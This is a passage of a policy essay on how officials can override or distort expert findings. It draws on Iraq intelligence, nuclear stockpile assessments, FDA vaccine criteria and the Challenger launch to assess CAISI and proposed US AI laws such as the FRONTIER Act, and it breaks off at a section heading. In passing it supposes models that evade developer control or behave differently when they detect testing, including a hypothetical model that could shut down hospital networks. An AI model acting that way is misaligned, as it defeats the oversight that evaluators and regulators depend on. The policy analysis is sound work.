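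The WMD Commission reported in 2005 that the analysts "universally agreed" that political pressure had never caused them to alter a judgement. But it added, in a passage quoted by The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, that their work environment "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not rule out that they misused it.

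The analysts' testimony deserves some weight, because by 2005 they had a strong reason to blame the White House for a disastrous mistake and didn't. But an analyst who admitted yielding to pressure would have been confessing to a serious professional failing, and an analyst who had gradually absorbed the prevailing view might not have known it.

Some pressure came from inside the CIA. Carnegie Endowment (2005), citing the commission's report, notes that two analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned the reliability of Curveball, an Iraqi defector. Much of the biological weapons assessment relied on his invented account of mobile germ-weapons laboratories. The commission also feared that "a culture of enforced consensus" had taken hold in the CIA's weapons centre. This evidence shows that people who expressed doubt could suffer for it, but not that the White House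 asked anyone to remove the analysts.

Rovner thinks political leaders did apply pressure, in both Washington and London. Because officials rarely leave a written order, he looks for three signs together: accusations from several sources, a break with normal methods, and reports that conceal uncertainty. He finds that estimates grew more ominous in the second half of 2002 without new information to support the change.

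Rovner also describes a competing explanation, that analysts had to guess from Saddam's past behaviour because United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. This explains the mistaken belief well but its timing less well, since the inspectors had been gone for almost four years when it hardened. Curveball's reports and the tubes, which arrived in 2000 and 2001, may account for some of the hardening. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) states that the change "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, which seems about right.

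### What a certificate is worth

A reader in 2002 could not tell how far the public paper departed from the experts' view. But readers who suspect that officials sometimes override experts can still work out how much a certificate should change their minds.

Suppose 80% of developers keep a certain promise. An expert examines each developer and reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, whether or not the developer complied. The official always passes on a favourable finding and overrides an unfavourable one with probability *b*.

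Of 1,000 developers, 800 complied and 200 did not. The expert clears 720 of the developers that complied and wrongly clears 20 of those that did not. That makes 740 favourable findings and 260 unfavourable ones, and the unfavourable group contains 80 developers that complied and 180 that did not.

If the official never overrides the expert, 740 developers get certificates and 720 of them, or 97%, complied. If the official overrides half the unfavourable findings at random, another 130 developers get certificates, but only 40 of those complied, so the share falls to 760 out of 870, or 87%. If the official overrides every unfavourable finding, all 1,000 developers get certificates and 800 of them, or 80%, complied. A reader would already have put the chance of compliance at 80% without seeing a certificate.

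The general formula divides the compliant developers with certificates by all developers with certificates:

*P*(complied, given a certificate) = (0.72 + 0.08*b*) / (0.74 + 0.26*b*)

| Chance of an override, *b* | Certificates | Certified developers that complied | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 720 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 766 | 728 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 870 | 760 | 87% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

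A reader who knows that the finding was unfavourable should put the chance of compliance at 80 in 260, or 31%. When *b* is 0.5, the certificates therefore cover 740 developers with a 97% chance of having complied and 130 with a 31% chance. Publishing the findings would let readers tell the two groups apart.

Small amounts of interference do more harm than the percentages suggest. With an honest official, compliant developers are nine times as likely as non-compliant ones to get a certificate (90% against 10%). If the official overrides one unfavourable finding in ten, the ratio drops to 4.8 (91% against 19%), so the certificate loses almost half its strength as evidence.

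Self-censorship can distort certification just as much. If experts change half their unfavourable findings to favourable ones before the official sees them, there are again 870 certificates, and a certified developer has an 87% chance of being compliant. But publishing the findings no longer helps, because they now match the certificates.

An official's record can help readers judge whether the official follows the expert. An official who always did so would approve ten unrelated developers in a row only about 5% of the time (0.74 to the tenth power). A reader who initially thought the official equally likely to always follow the expert or always certify should, after ten approvals, be about 95% sure that the official always certifies. The eleventh certificate would then imply an 81% chance of compliance, barely higher than the chance without a certificate. The record is weaker evidence about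 the official if nearly all developers comply.

A refusal is more informative in this example, because the official refuses only after an unfavourable finding. A refused developer therefore has a 31% chance of having complied, however many other unfavourable findings the official overrides. But some officials want to refuse, as Trump did with Iran in 2017. If an official never overrode an unfavourable finding but blocked a fifth of the favourable ones, there would be 408 refusals, and 224 of those developers (55%) would have complied.

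### When the official knows more than the expert

So far we have assumed that the official knows nothing the expert doesn't, which makes every override look like a mistake. Real officials may have information the evaluators lacked, such as intercepted messages or an explanation from the company that arrived after the evaluation ended.

Suppose the official has a second source that is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the expert's. The official consults it only after an unfavourable finding and overrides the expert when it indicates compliance. Of the developers with unfavourable findings, 72 of the 80 compliant ones and 18 of the 180 noncompliant ones then get certificates. That brings the total to 830 certified developers, of whom 792, or 95%, complied. If the official had made the same number of overrides at random, the figure would have been 90%.

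These certificates are slightly less reliable than those from an official who never overrides the expert, which are right 97% of the time. But the informed official makes far fewer mistakes overall, with 38 wrong certificates and 8 wrong refusals, compared with 20 wrong certificates and 80 wrong refusals when the official always follows the expert. A rule against overrides would protect the certificate's value but treat many honest developers unfairly.

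How much the official's extra source adds depends heavily on whether it is independent of the expert's analysis. If the source is the developer's chief executive, or an intelligence report based on the same network logs the expert used, it may repeat the expert's error or add nothing. Outsiders also can't distinguish an official who has good secret information from one who only claims to.

If an official disclosed the override, readers would start from 31% and judge the reasons for it. If they believed that an independent source as good as the expert supported the override, the two would cancel out and readers would return to 80%. The official could still issue the certificate, but could not claim the expert's support for it.

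The exact figures shouldn't be applied to real developers. Nobody has measured how often evaluators of frontier models reach the right conclusion about a company's conduct, and they may miss real breaches far more often than they report false ones.

### CAISI under the Commerce Secretary

CAISI has little formal protection against these pressures. Its testers ultimately work for the Commerce Secretary, who restricted and then cleared Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Secretary may want a particular finding about a company, and also has a general interest in American technology selling well because the department promotes American exports.

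CAISI changed direction abruptly in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February, soon after the change of administration. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission, which included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An elected government may reasonably change an agency's priorities, but this change required CAISI to advocate for the industry abroad as well as test its products.

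Staffing is a less visible vulnerability. Rovner worried in 2008 that intelligence analysts were leaving for better-paid private work, which weakened professional norms and left agencies with inexperienced staff. AI testers face a similar temptation, and the better-paid job may be at a company whose model they have just evaluated. Betts asks how far down the intelligence agencies political influence on hiring and promotion will reach, and whether neutral professionals will stay. The same questions apply to CAISI, where replacing a few specialists could change what the office can detect.

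The table separates public evidence of influence from opportunities that nobody may have used.

| Route | What is documented | What is only an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | The new name and mission of June 2025 | Replacing testers who reach unwelcome findings |
| Narrowing the question | The White House's July 2025 AI plan asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points | Avoiding questions that might embarrass American developers |
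| Changing the standard of proof | No known example | Demanding proof of danger from American models and proof of safety from Chinese ones |
| Editing out doubt | Lutnick's claim about "foreign AI" went beyond CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | Changing the text of an evaluation before its release |
| Delaying the report | Officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations | Holding back a particular result until after a decision |
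| Self-censorship | No known example | Softening a finding to keep a job or get one at a developer |

Some of the documented cases are mild. It is fair to ask whether a Chinese model repeats propaganda, and Lutnick's exaggeration did not alter CAISI's report, which anyone could read. The order to stop publishing is more serious because it applied to anything CAISI might have found.

Competition with China gives officials a reason to favour the conclusion that American models are better and safer. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek supported that conclusion. The result may well be right, and other researchers can repeat many of the tests. But if officials would have withheld an evaluation that favoured DeepSeek, the published one should persuade readers less, for the same reason that an override weakens a certificate.

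In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that relies on a model has a reason to prefer a favourable finding about it, but the contracts also give officials a way to punish a company, as happened to Anthropic when it refused some military uses. Developers also lobby on AI legislation and can speak to the White House without going through CAISI, as Amazon's chief executive did about the flaw in Fable 5.

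That call is a documented case of influence on a government decision, but it isn't evidence that a company changed one of CAISI's findings. The contracts and the lobbying don't establish that either, though they are good reasons to ask who saw a draft evaluation and what they wanted changed.

Rovner and Betts might see some merit in the order to stop publishing. Both think secrecy can reduce politicization, because officials have less reason to distort a report that their opponents will never read. All of Rovner's cases of politicization followed public debate about the estimates. The argument is strong for intelligence that only informs a private decision, but it fits certification poorly, because the official still announces a conclusion in public and needs it to sound well founded. If CAISI's evaluation stays secret, the pressure to reach a convenient conclusion remains, and outsiders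 can't tell whether the official followed the testers or overrode them.

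## Which procedures have kept expert findings intact on the way to the decision?

Every year, the directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories report on the condition of the country's warheads, and the cabinet secretaries who carry their reports to the president may not change them. No law seems to require the Commerce Secretary to pass on the findings of CAISI's testers in the testers' own words.

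The reports began as a substitute for nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after 1,030 tests. When President Clinton backed a treaty in 1995 to ban all such tests, he needed another way to find out whether the country's nuclear weapons still worked, so he ordered an annual review. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a study by Congress's audit office, he also said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told him that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the testing moratorium continued, and Congress wrote the annual review into law in 2002.

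Nuclear officials call the annual review an assessment, although Clinton called it a certification. A laboratory certifies a warhead once, when it establishes that the design meets its military requirements. Each year, the laboratory directors assess whether the warhead still meets them. Their reports are therefore expert findings, and the conclusion that the two Secretaries attach is the closest thing to an executive certification.

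### How the stockpile reports reach Congress

Technicians first take randomly chosen weapons apart and test the pieces. Laboratory scientists then compare two numbers for each critical factor: the margin, which is the distance from the point of failure, and the uncertainty in that margin. Suppose a part must deliver 50 units of energy and the scientists expect 62, give or take 8. The margin of 12 is one and a half times the uncertainty, which is comfortable. If ageing cuts the expected figure to 57, the margin falls to 7. The part would probably still work, but the scientists could no longer rule out failure. (These numbers are invented.)

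A "red team" with experts from all three laboratories then challenges the work. GAO found that red-team members could interview employees without telling managers, but had no budget for their own experiments. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives, also assess each other's warheads using separate computer models. This is a stronger check than rereading the first team's calculations, because two teams that model the physics differently are less likely to make the same mistake. Outside reviewers can also catch errors. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (National Academies, 2015) describes a mathematical error in a safety signal that reviewers at Sandia, the third laboratory, had missed. A British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found it.

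Each director reports by 1 December under a law that was formerly section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code and is now part of title 10. As reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the law requires the director to give the results, summarise the red team's findings and determine whether any underground test is necessary. The director must also name tests that would be useful but not necessary, and anything that makes the weapons harder to judge accurately. Under a similar rule, the evaluators of Larkfield, the invented AI developer, would have had to mention its 30 unlogged runs. Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, wrote that nobody can change the specifics of the letter once the laboratory issues it (Wallace 2018, in *Developing the Annual Assessment*).

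The commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, reports separately. His main advisers are mostly retired laboratory staff, military personnel and contractors, and they point out where they disagree with the laboratories.

The two Secretaries must send the president every report "without change" by 1 February. They may add comments and conclusions, including any disagreement with a director. The president must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If he doesn't, the directors and the commander brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March, so he can't keep a finding from Congress by failing to forward it.

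All of it is classified, so this procedure protects the experts' voice in Congress but gives them none in public.

### What reviewers found

The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2002), chaired by the physicist John Foster, told Congress that the process was adequate for the time being but not for the long run. The panel thought the reviewers had become complacent and too often found reasons not to investigate a possible failure. It also thought their question, whether a technical problem required a return to testing, was too narrow. The panel proposed the red teams, and Congress made them compulsory later in 2002.

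Better reviewers couldn't supply data that the old nuclear tests hadn't collected. An earlier GAO report, also called *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), pointed out that those tests had seldom measured the uncertainties in particular parts of the explosive, so scientists had to extrapolate much of what they needed. But *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013) says a National Research Council committee found no problem with the quality of the scientists' work that would prevent certification. Two years later the National Academies reported a concern that the two design laboratories were becoming too alike as they shared staff and computer codes, which would make their checks on each other less valuable.

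The laboratories also have money at stake. Foster's panel met reluctance to spend on readiness for a nuclear test, because many people believed that testing would never resume and that the money would come out of their other programmes. But not all the financial incentives favour the same conclusion. A director who reports that only a nuclear test can settle a question casts doubt on the science meant to replace testing, for which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the laboratories, requested $4.6 billion for 2027. Reports of worrying signs of age strengthen the case for new parts, and the agency wanted $4.9 billion to make plutonium pits, the cores of the weapons (Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). GAO reports that the agency told the laboratories not to turn their technical reports into "advocacy platforms"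 for particular upgrades or facilities, which suggests that some scientists had been tempted to do so.

The ban on changes is also limited to the final reports. GAO found that each underlying technical report went through three to five drafts and that NNSA officials commented on them. The comments were supposed to concern accuracy, and GAO does not allege that officials misused them. But an official who wanted softer wording would have months to ask for it before the ban applied.

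The ban also doesn't cover other studies. In August 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, accused NNSA of trying to withhold the unclassified summary of a study that Congress had ordered on how plutonium ages. *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the findings cast doubt on the urgency of making new pits. The group had already criticised the pit programme, so its reading of the science needs checking against the summary, which is now public.

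Public descriptions of the reports tend to omit disagreements, so even a true description can leave the impression that everybody agreed. Ernest Moniz, a former Energy Secretary, said that the directors, the commander and the Secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that there is no need to resume explosive testing (Moniz, in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*). But GAO found that the 2005 package recorded disagreements between the commander and the directors over the *long-term* need for tests, and between Los Alamos and Livermore over whether their scientific tools were adequate.

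President Trump put the procedure under unusual strain on 30 October 2025, when he announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. The laboratories had completed that year's certification on 22 September, according to Goodman and Mallin, two former officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said Trump meant tests without a nuclear explosion, but in March 2026 a State Department official would not rule out full explosions. Two days later, Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US nuclear forces, told senators that he supported the latest certification, in which the two departments had found their existing tests sufficient (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026).

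The finding still stood after a presidential announcement that suggested the opposite, and a serving admiral could repeat it in public. That is good evidence that the procedure works, though the directors had finished their reports before Trump spoke. The 2026 reports are the first they have written since, and the public can't read them. The finding also doesn't bind the president. The agency stays ready to test for technical reasons "or if otherwise directed by the President" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025), and a president might want an explosion to impress Russia even if every warhead works.

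The cycle takes about 14 months. Officials told GAO they would never use it for an urgent problem and would go straight to the president instead.

### Vaccine criteria that came before the results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protected its scientists in 2020 by publishing the standard of proof before anyone knew which COVID-19 vaccines would meet it. In June it said that a vaccine should cut cases by at least half compared with a placebo, and that the lower end of the confidence interval for that reduction should be above 30%. In October it added that, before an emergency authorization, companies should follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the last dose to look for side effects and early loss of protection.

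Two months of follow-up would push any authorization past the presidential election on 3 November. Trump said in September that the White House might not approve the new guidance, which he thought sounded political. *The New York Times* then reported that senior White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, were blocking it. On 6 October the FDA posted the criteria in briefing papers for its advisory committee of outside scientists, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Agency staff had already told the companies what they expected, so a veto by then would have changed little and caused embarrassment.

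When Pfizer reported its results, nobody had to argue about the pass mark. The trial had recorded 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. On 10 December the committee debated the data in a public broadcast and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. *The Washington Post* reported that Meadows had told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it by that evening or resign. Hahn called this an untrue account of the conversation. Even if the report was right, the pressure came after the reviewers and the committee had reached their view, and could have changed the authorisation date by perhaps a day.

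Earlier that year, the FDA had used the same emergency power without a published threshold or a committee meeting. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March and revoked the authorisation in June. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients, and Hahn had to apologise for overstating the benefit. The comparison is imperfect, because sick patients had few alternatives and doctors had less data. But the vaccine process made that sort of mistake much less likely, since anyone could compare the commissioner's claim with the committee's papers.

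The procedure mainly protects the experts' ability to speak publicly. Although the company runs the trial, the experts also get fairly good evidence, because FDA staff reanalyse individual patients' records. Authorisation took three weeks from Pfizer's application, while more than a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day. Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December.

Officials can get around such a committee by not convening it, ignoring its vote, which is only advisory, or replacing its members. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of a separate committee that recommends how Americans should use vaccines. A committee's meetings remain public after such a change, but the public hears different experts.

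### Recorded dissent in intelligence reports

After the intelligence mistakes about Iraq, Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to protect analysts' objectivity. The resulting rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2007), requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. A 2015 revision ties words to probabilities. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. An editor who changes "likely" to "very likely" therefore changes the stated probability.

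Agencies that disagree with a joint estimate can record their dissent in it. They could also do this before 2007, but the public paper on Iraq left the dissents out. A recorded dissent therefore reaches only the people who read a version that includes it.

Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an ombudsman in the director's office. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, sent the Senate Intelligence Committee a report on the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts working on Russia and China had used different standards for similar conduct, and that some China analysts had hesitated to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. He usefully identified problems among analysts as well as officials, but his report came two months after the election. The director, John Ratcliffe, cited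 it to support his view that analysts had understated China's efforts.

A case from 2025 shows that the standards can protect a finding without protecting the jobs of the managers involved. *The New York Times* reported that Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Director Tulsi Gabbard, had asked the National Intelligence Council to rework its analysis of a Venezuelan gang. The council's next paper still concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang, which was awkward for the White House. Gabbard then dismissed managers at the council.

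These procedures protect the written finding and the analyst's ability to be heard inside government, but they do little for the analyst's personal independence. They take hardly any time, since analysts can write a dissent in an afternoon. How well they work depends heavily on secrecy, because most of the readers who could notice a missing dissent work for the government.

### Who could stop a shuttle launch?

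On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and rubber stiffens in the cold. The forecast was below freezing, and no shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F (12°C).

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the evidence. The company's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". They then reversed the recommendation, although the engineers had not changed their minds, and a vice president signed a statement in favour of launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign. The booster failed, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

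The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval had never heard of the objection. They had a company attestation, but the expert finding against it had only reached the level below them. The commission also thought that managers had reversed the burden of proof by expecting the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe.

The engineers could have made a better case. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, some of them in warm weather, and saw no clear pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones is about one in 300. A good reviewer assigned to challenge the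 analysis would have asked for the missing flights. The managers asked for more certainty, and when the engineers couldn't provide it, they took that as permission to launch.

NASA had also flagged the seals in 1985 as a problem that should hold up launches. Mulloy, the manager responsible for the schedule, was also in charge of exceptions to that restriction, and he had waived it for every flight after that.

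This arrangement outlasted the *Challenger* reforms. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of *Columbia* during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The investigation board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would own the safety requirements, decide on every waiver and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually gave this authority to engineers who report to its chief engineer rather than the programme manager.

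The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both declared *Discovery* "no-go" because foam might still come off its fuel tank. They put their objection in writing but accepted the launch because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. This time the objection reached the person making the decision. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled it and explained his reasons in public. *Discovery* flew in July and landed safely, but that doesn't prove he was right, since even a one-in-fifty risk of disaster usually ends well.

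Separate technical authority protects engineers' personal independence because the manager they may have to contradict no longer controls their money and promotion. At NASA, it also adds a second chain of command and slows decisions. The protection does not apply at the top, where the administrator supervises both the chief engineer and the people who want to launch.

### An illustration: the letter on Fable 5

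Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and cleared it eighteen days later. No procedure like the stockpile's existed for that decision, so the right-hand column is a hypothetical showing how such a procedure would have applied.

| Role | Nuclear stockpile | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the finding | The laboratory directors | CAISI's director, on whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new and how often the new safeguards blocked it |
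| Challenges it | Red teams and the rival laboratory | Testers from the NSA and the UK AI Security Institute, with their own prompts |
| Writes separately | The commander of US Strategic Command | The NSA's director, on whether a foreign army could get the model and use it |
| Forwards both reports unchanged | The Secretaries of Energy and Defense | The Commerce Secretary, with his comments and decision |
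| Receives them | The president, then Congress | The president, then the commerce and intelligence committees |
| Acts if nobody forwards them | The directors and the commander brief Congress | The two directors brief the committees |

Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June without waiting for a letter, just as nuclear officials would not wait for the annual cycle in an emergency. The letters would have been due before he lifted the controls on 30 June. He could have overruled their conclusions, but Congress would have known what CAISI thought of the old safeguards and when it reached that view, whereas the public record has only Anthropic's paraphrase.

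Officials could reasonably keep some things from the public: the prompts that beat the safeguard, unrepaired software flaws, the classified benchmark, intelligence sources and Anthropic's trade secrets. The committees would see all of these except perhaps the trade secrets. Officials would have to disclose which agency ran the tests, the model version, the dates, the question, the conclusion in the testers' own words and whether anyone dissented. This is more open than the stockpile law, which would let officials classify all of this information.

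The analogy fails in at least three places.

*Private developers.* The government owns the warheads and the records of every test, but Anthropic owns Fable, and CAISI examines it under an agreement. A developer that expected a hostile letter to Congress might offer less access next time. It would also have a fair claim to respond before the letter was sent, since a mistaken letter could lose it customers, a risk that doesn't arise with warheads.

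*Fast-changing models.* The warheads that Wallace assessed in 2018 were decades old, and their designers had exploded earlier versions underground. Anthropic trained a new safeguard for Fable in less than three weeks. A letter that took 14 months would describe a product no longer in use, so CAISI would have to write its letter within days and state which version it had tested. Red teams would have much less time to find what the first team missed.

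Safety margins are harder to measure for AI models than for warheads. Weapons scientists know what yield a warhead must produce, so they can calculate a margin and compare it with the uncertainty. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes too dangerous to release, so there is no agreed point from which to measure a margin. The uncertainty can also be very large, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike warheads, models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

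## What would AI laws and bills require an official to find, and on whose evidence?

No American law gives AI testers the protection that the nuclear laboratory directors have. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would let an official halt a frontier model or require developers to submit to tests. The bills would give reviewers much better access to the companies but leave the official largely free to disregard the reviewers' findings.

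The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most detailed of these bills. It replaced their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released in June. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). None of these bills is law, but the European Union and several American states have AI laws.

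| Instrument | Finding | Signatory | Required analysis | Publication | If experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency order | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security | Final orders, renewals and withdrawals, with redactions | The Secretary decides |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Whether the developer follows the rules and its safeguards are adequate | A licensed IVO | The IVO's own review | CAISI analyses the reports | The draft lists no emergency order to dispute |
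| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Only that the developer takes part in testing | Nobody certifies the model | Energy Department tests, with outside assessments where feasible | Results go to the developer, and a yearly plan to Congress | A bad result does not block release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A serious incident outside testing | The Department of Homeland Security | The department consults Commerce and intelligence officials | No duty reported | The department decides |
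| State laws | No official finding about a model | The developer and, in Illinois, an auditor | Mostly the developer's own | The developer's framework and reports | The state can sue over a violation |
| EU AI Act | A serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, before the Commission asks for safeguards | The European Commission | An evaluation by the AI Office | No duty to publish experts' alerts | The Commission decides |

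### The private reviewers

The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer, which would need the annual audit, has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the past three years. A "very large" developer, which would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

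Under the bill, the safeguards that an IVO reviews are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO's engineers might estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, but they have no special expertise in judging how many new medicines would justify that chance. A private body would therefore sign what looks like an expert finding but includes a policy judgement.

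The Under Secretary for AI Security would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That gives it a good reason to report bad news. But the Under Secretary must also revoke a licence on finding that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. Because almost any method in AI could be called obsolete after a year, an official who disliked an IVO's conclusions could easily find a reason to remove it. Expert panels would help somewhat if the Under Secretary convened them to advise on these decisions.

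Licensed IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured person could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. This protection lets reviewers write frankly, but it also weakens their incentive to be careful.

The first regular assessment might arrive two years after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The IVO would then have up to six months to report.

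### What counts as imminent?

The Commerce Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before using the emergency power, which extends to a company's internal use of a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

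The definition of "imminent" is much looser. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" describes the risk, not the disaster, so if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the risk is arguably present today even if nobody is planning an attack. A Secretary who wanted to stop a model could therefore honestly sign the finding for almost any dangerous system, but could also use the everyday meaning of "imminent" to find no such risk and leave the model alone. Officials had the same freedom with the word "possess" when they certified Pakistan.

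The bill improves on the Pakistan law in one respect. The Secretary would have to give reasons for the finding, so readers could work out which meaning of "imminent" the Secretary had used.

This power would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The provision looks like a response to June's order against Anthropic, which came six weeks before the bill, but it might not have stopped that order. Howard Lutnick justified it by the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, which is a different legal ground. Anthropic would have had to persuade a court that officials really feared a catastrophe and had chosen the export rules for convenience.

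### One referral, day by day

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has grown large enough to need an IVO, whose last report was favourable. The IVO now determines that a model Larkfield uses internally can escape the company's control and shut down hospital networks, and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The table follows the bill's deadlines. The bill sets no date for the Secretary's decision to act, so the table places it on day 5 by assumption.

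| Day | Event | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO makes its determination | The IVO |
| 3 at the latest | The IVO refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary (the 72-hour limit) | The Secretary, and state attorneys general who have signed up for referrals |
| 5 | The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and issues a provisional order | Larkfield |
| 7 at the latest | The IVO files a supplemental report withdrawing its favourable finding | The Under Secretary, Larkfield and those attorneys general |
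| 8 at the latest | The Secretary sends the order to Congress | Four committees |
| 15 at the latest | Larkfield applies for a hearing | The Secretary |
| 45 at the latest | The Secretary rules, after having to show "adequate evidence" for the order | Larkfield |
| 50 at the latest | The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding, or the provisional order lapses after its 45 days | Congress and, once the Secretary publishes it, the public |
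| 140 at the latest | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding | Congress and the public, if the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary would normally have to warn Larkfield before a provisional order and let it fix the problem, but could skip the warning by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for it. The provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination", which the Secretary can make before anybody has prepared a technical assessment. This is reasonable in an emergency, and the 45-day limit stops a hasty judgement from becoming permanent by default.

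The Secretary never has to consult the IVO or respond to it. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention IVOs. A referral is "for consideration", but the Secretary has no deadline for considering it and no duty to tell the IVO the outcome. By contrast, if Larkfield asked the Secretary to lift the order, it would get a decision within 14 days, with written reasons if the request was refused.

Suppose the Secretary reads the referral on day 3 and does nothing. Congress would not learn of the referral from the bill's notices or half-yearly reports, which cover orders but not referrals that led to no action. Larkfield would still have to send the IVO a plan to fix the problem, and the IVO would give a signed opinion on the plan. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, would receive both documents by day 28 and could then demand a new assessment but could not issue an order.

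The public might learn nothing for months, because the bill requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each regular IVO report but not of supplemental reports, and it exempts all of these documents from freedom-of-information requests. Larkfield could leave the old favourable report on its website while its IVO believed that the model was an imminent danger. A state attorney general who had signed up would know, but could sue Larkfield only for breaking the bill's rules, for instance by refusing the IVO access, and not because the model was dangerous.

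One added sentence would fix much of this by requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and to send the referral and the answer to Congress. The nuclear laboratory directors have a stronger power, since they can go to the committees themselves.

The Secretary could also act against the IVO's advice. If the IVO thought a model safe and the Secretary ordered a suspension, the written finding would not have to mention the IVO's opinion. Larkfield would presumably produce it at the hearing, but the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would preside. (Judges could review a final order, and a later section considers how much that is worth.)

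### Earlier and rival bills

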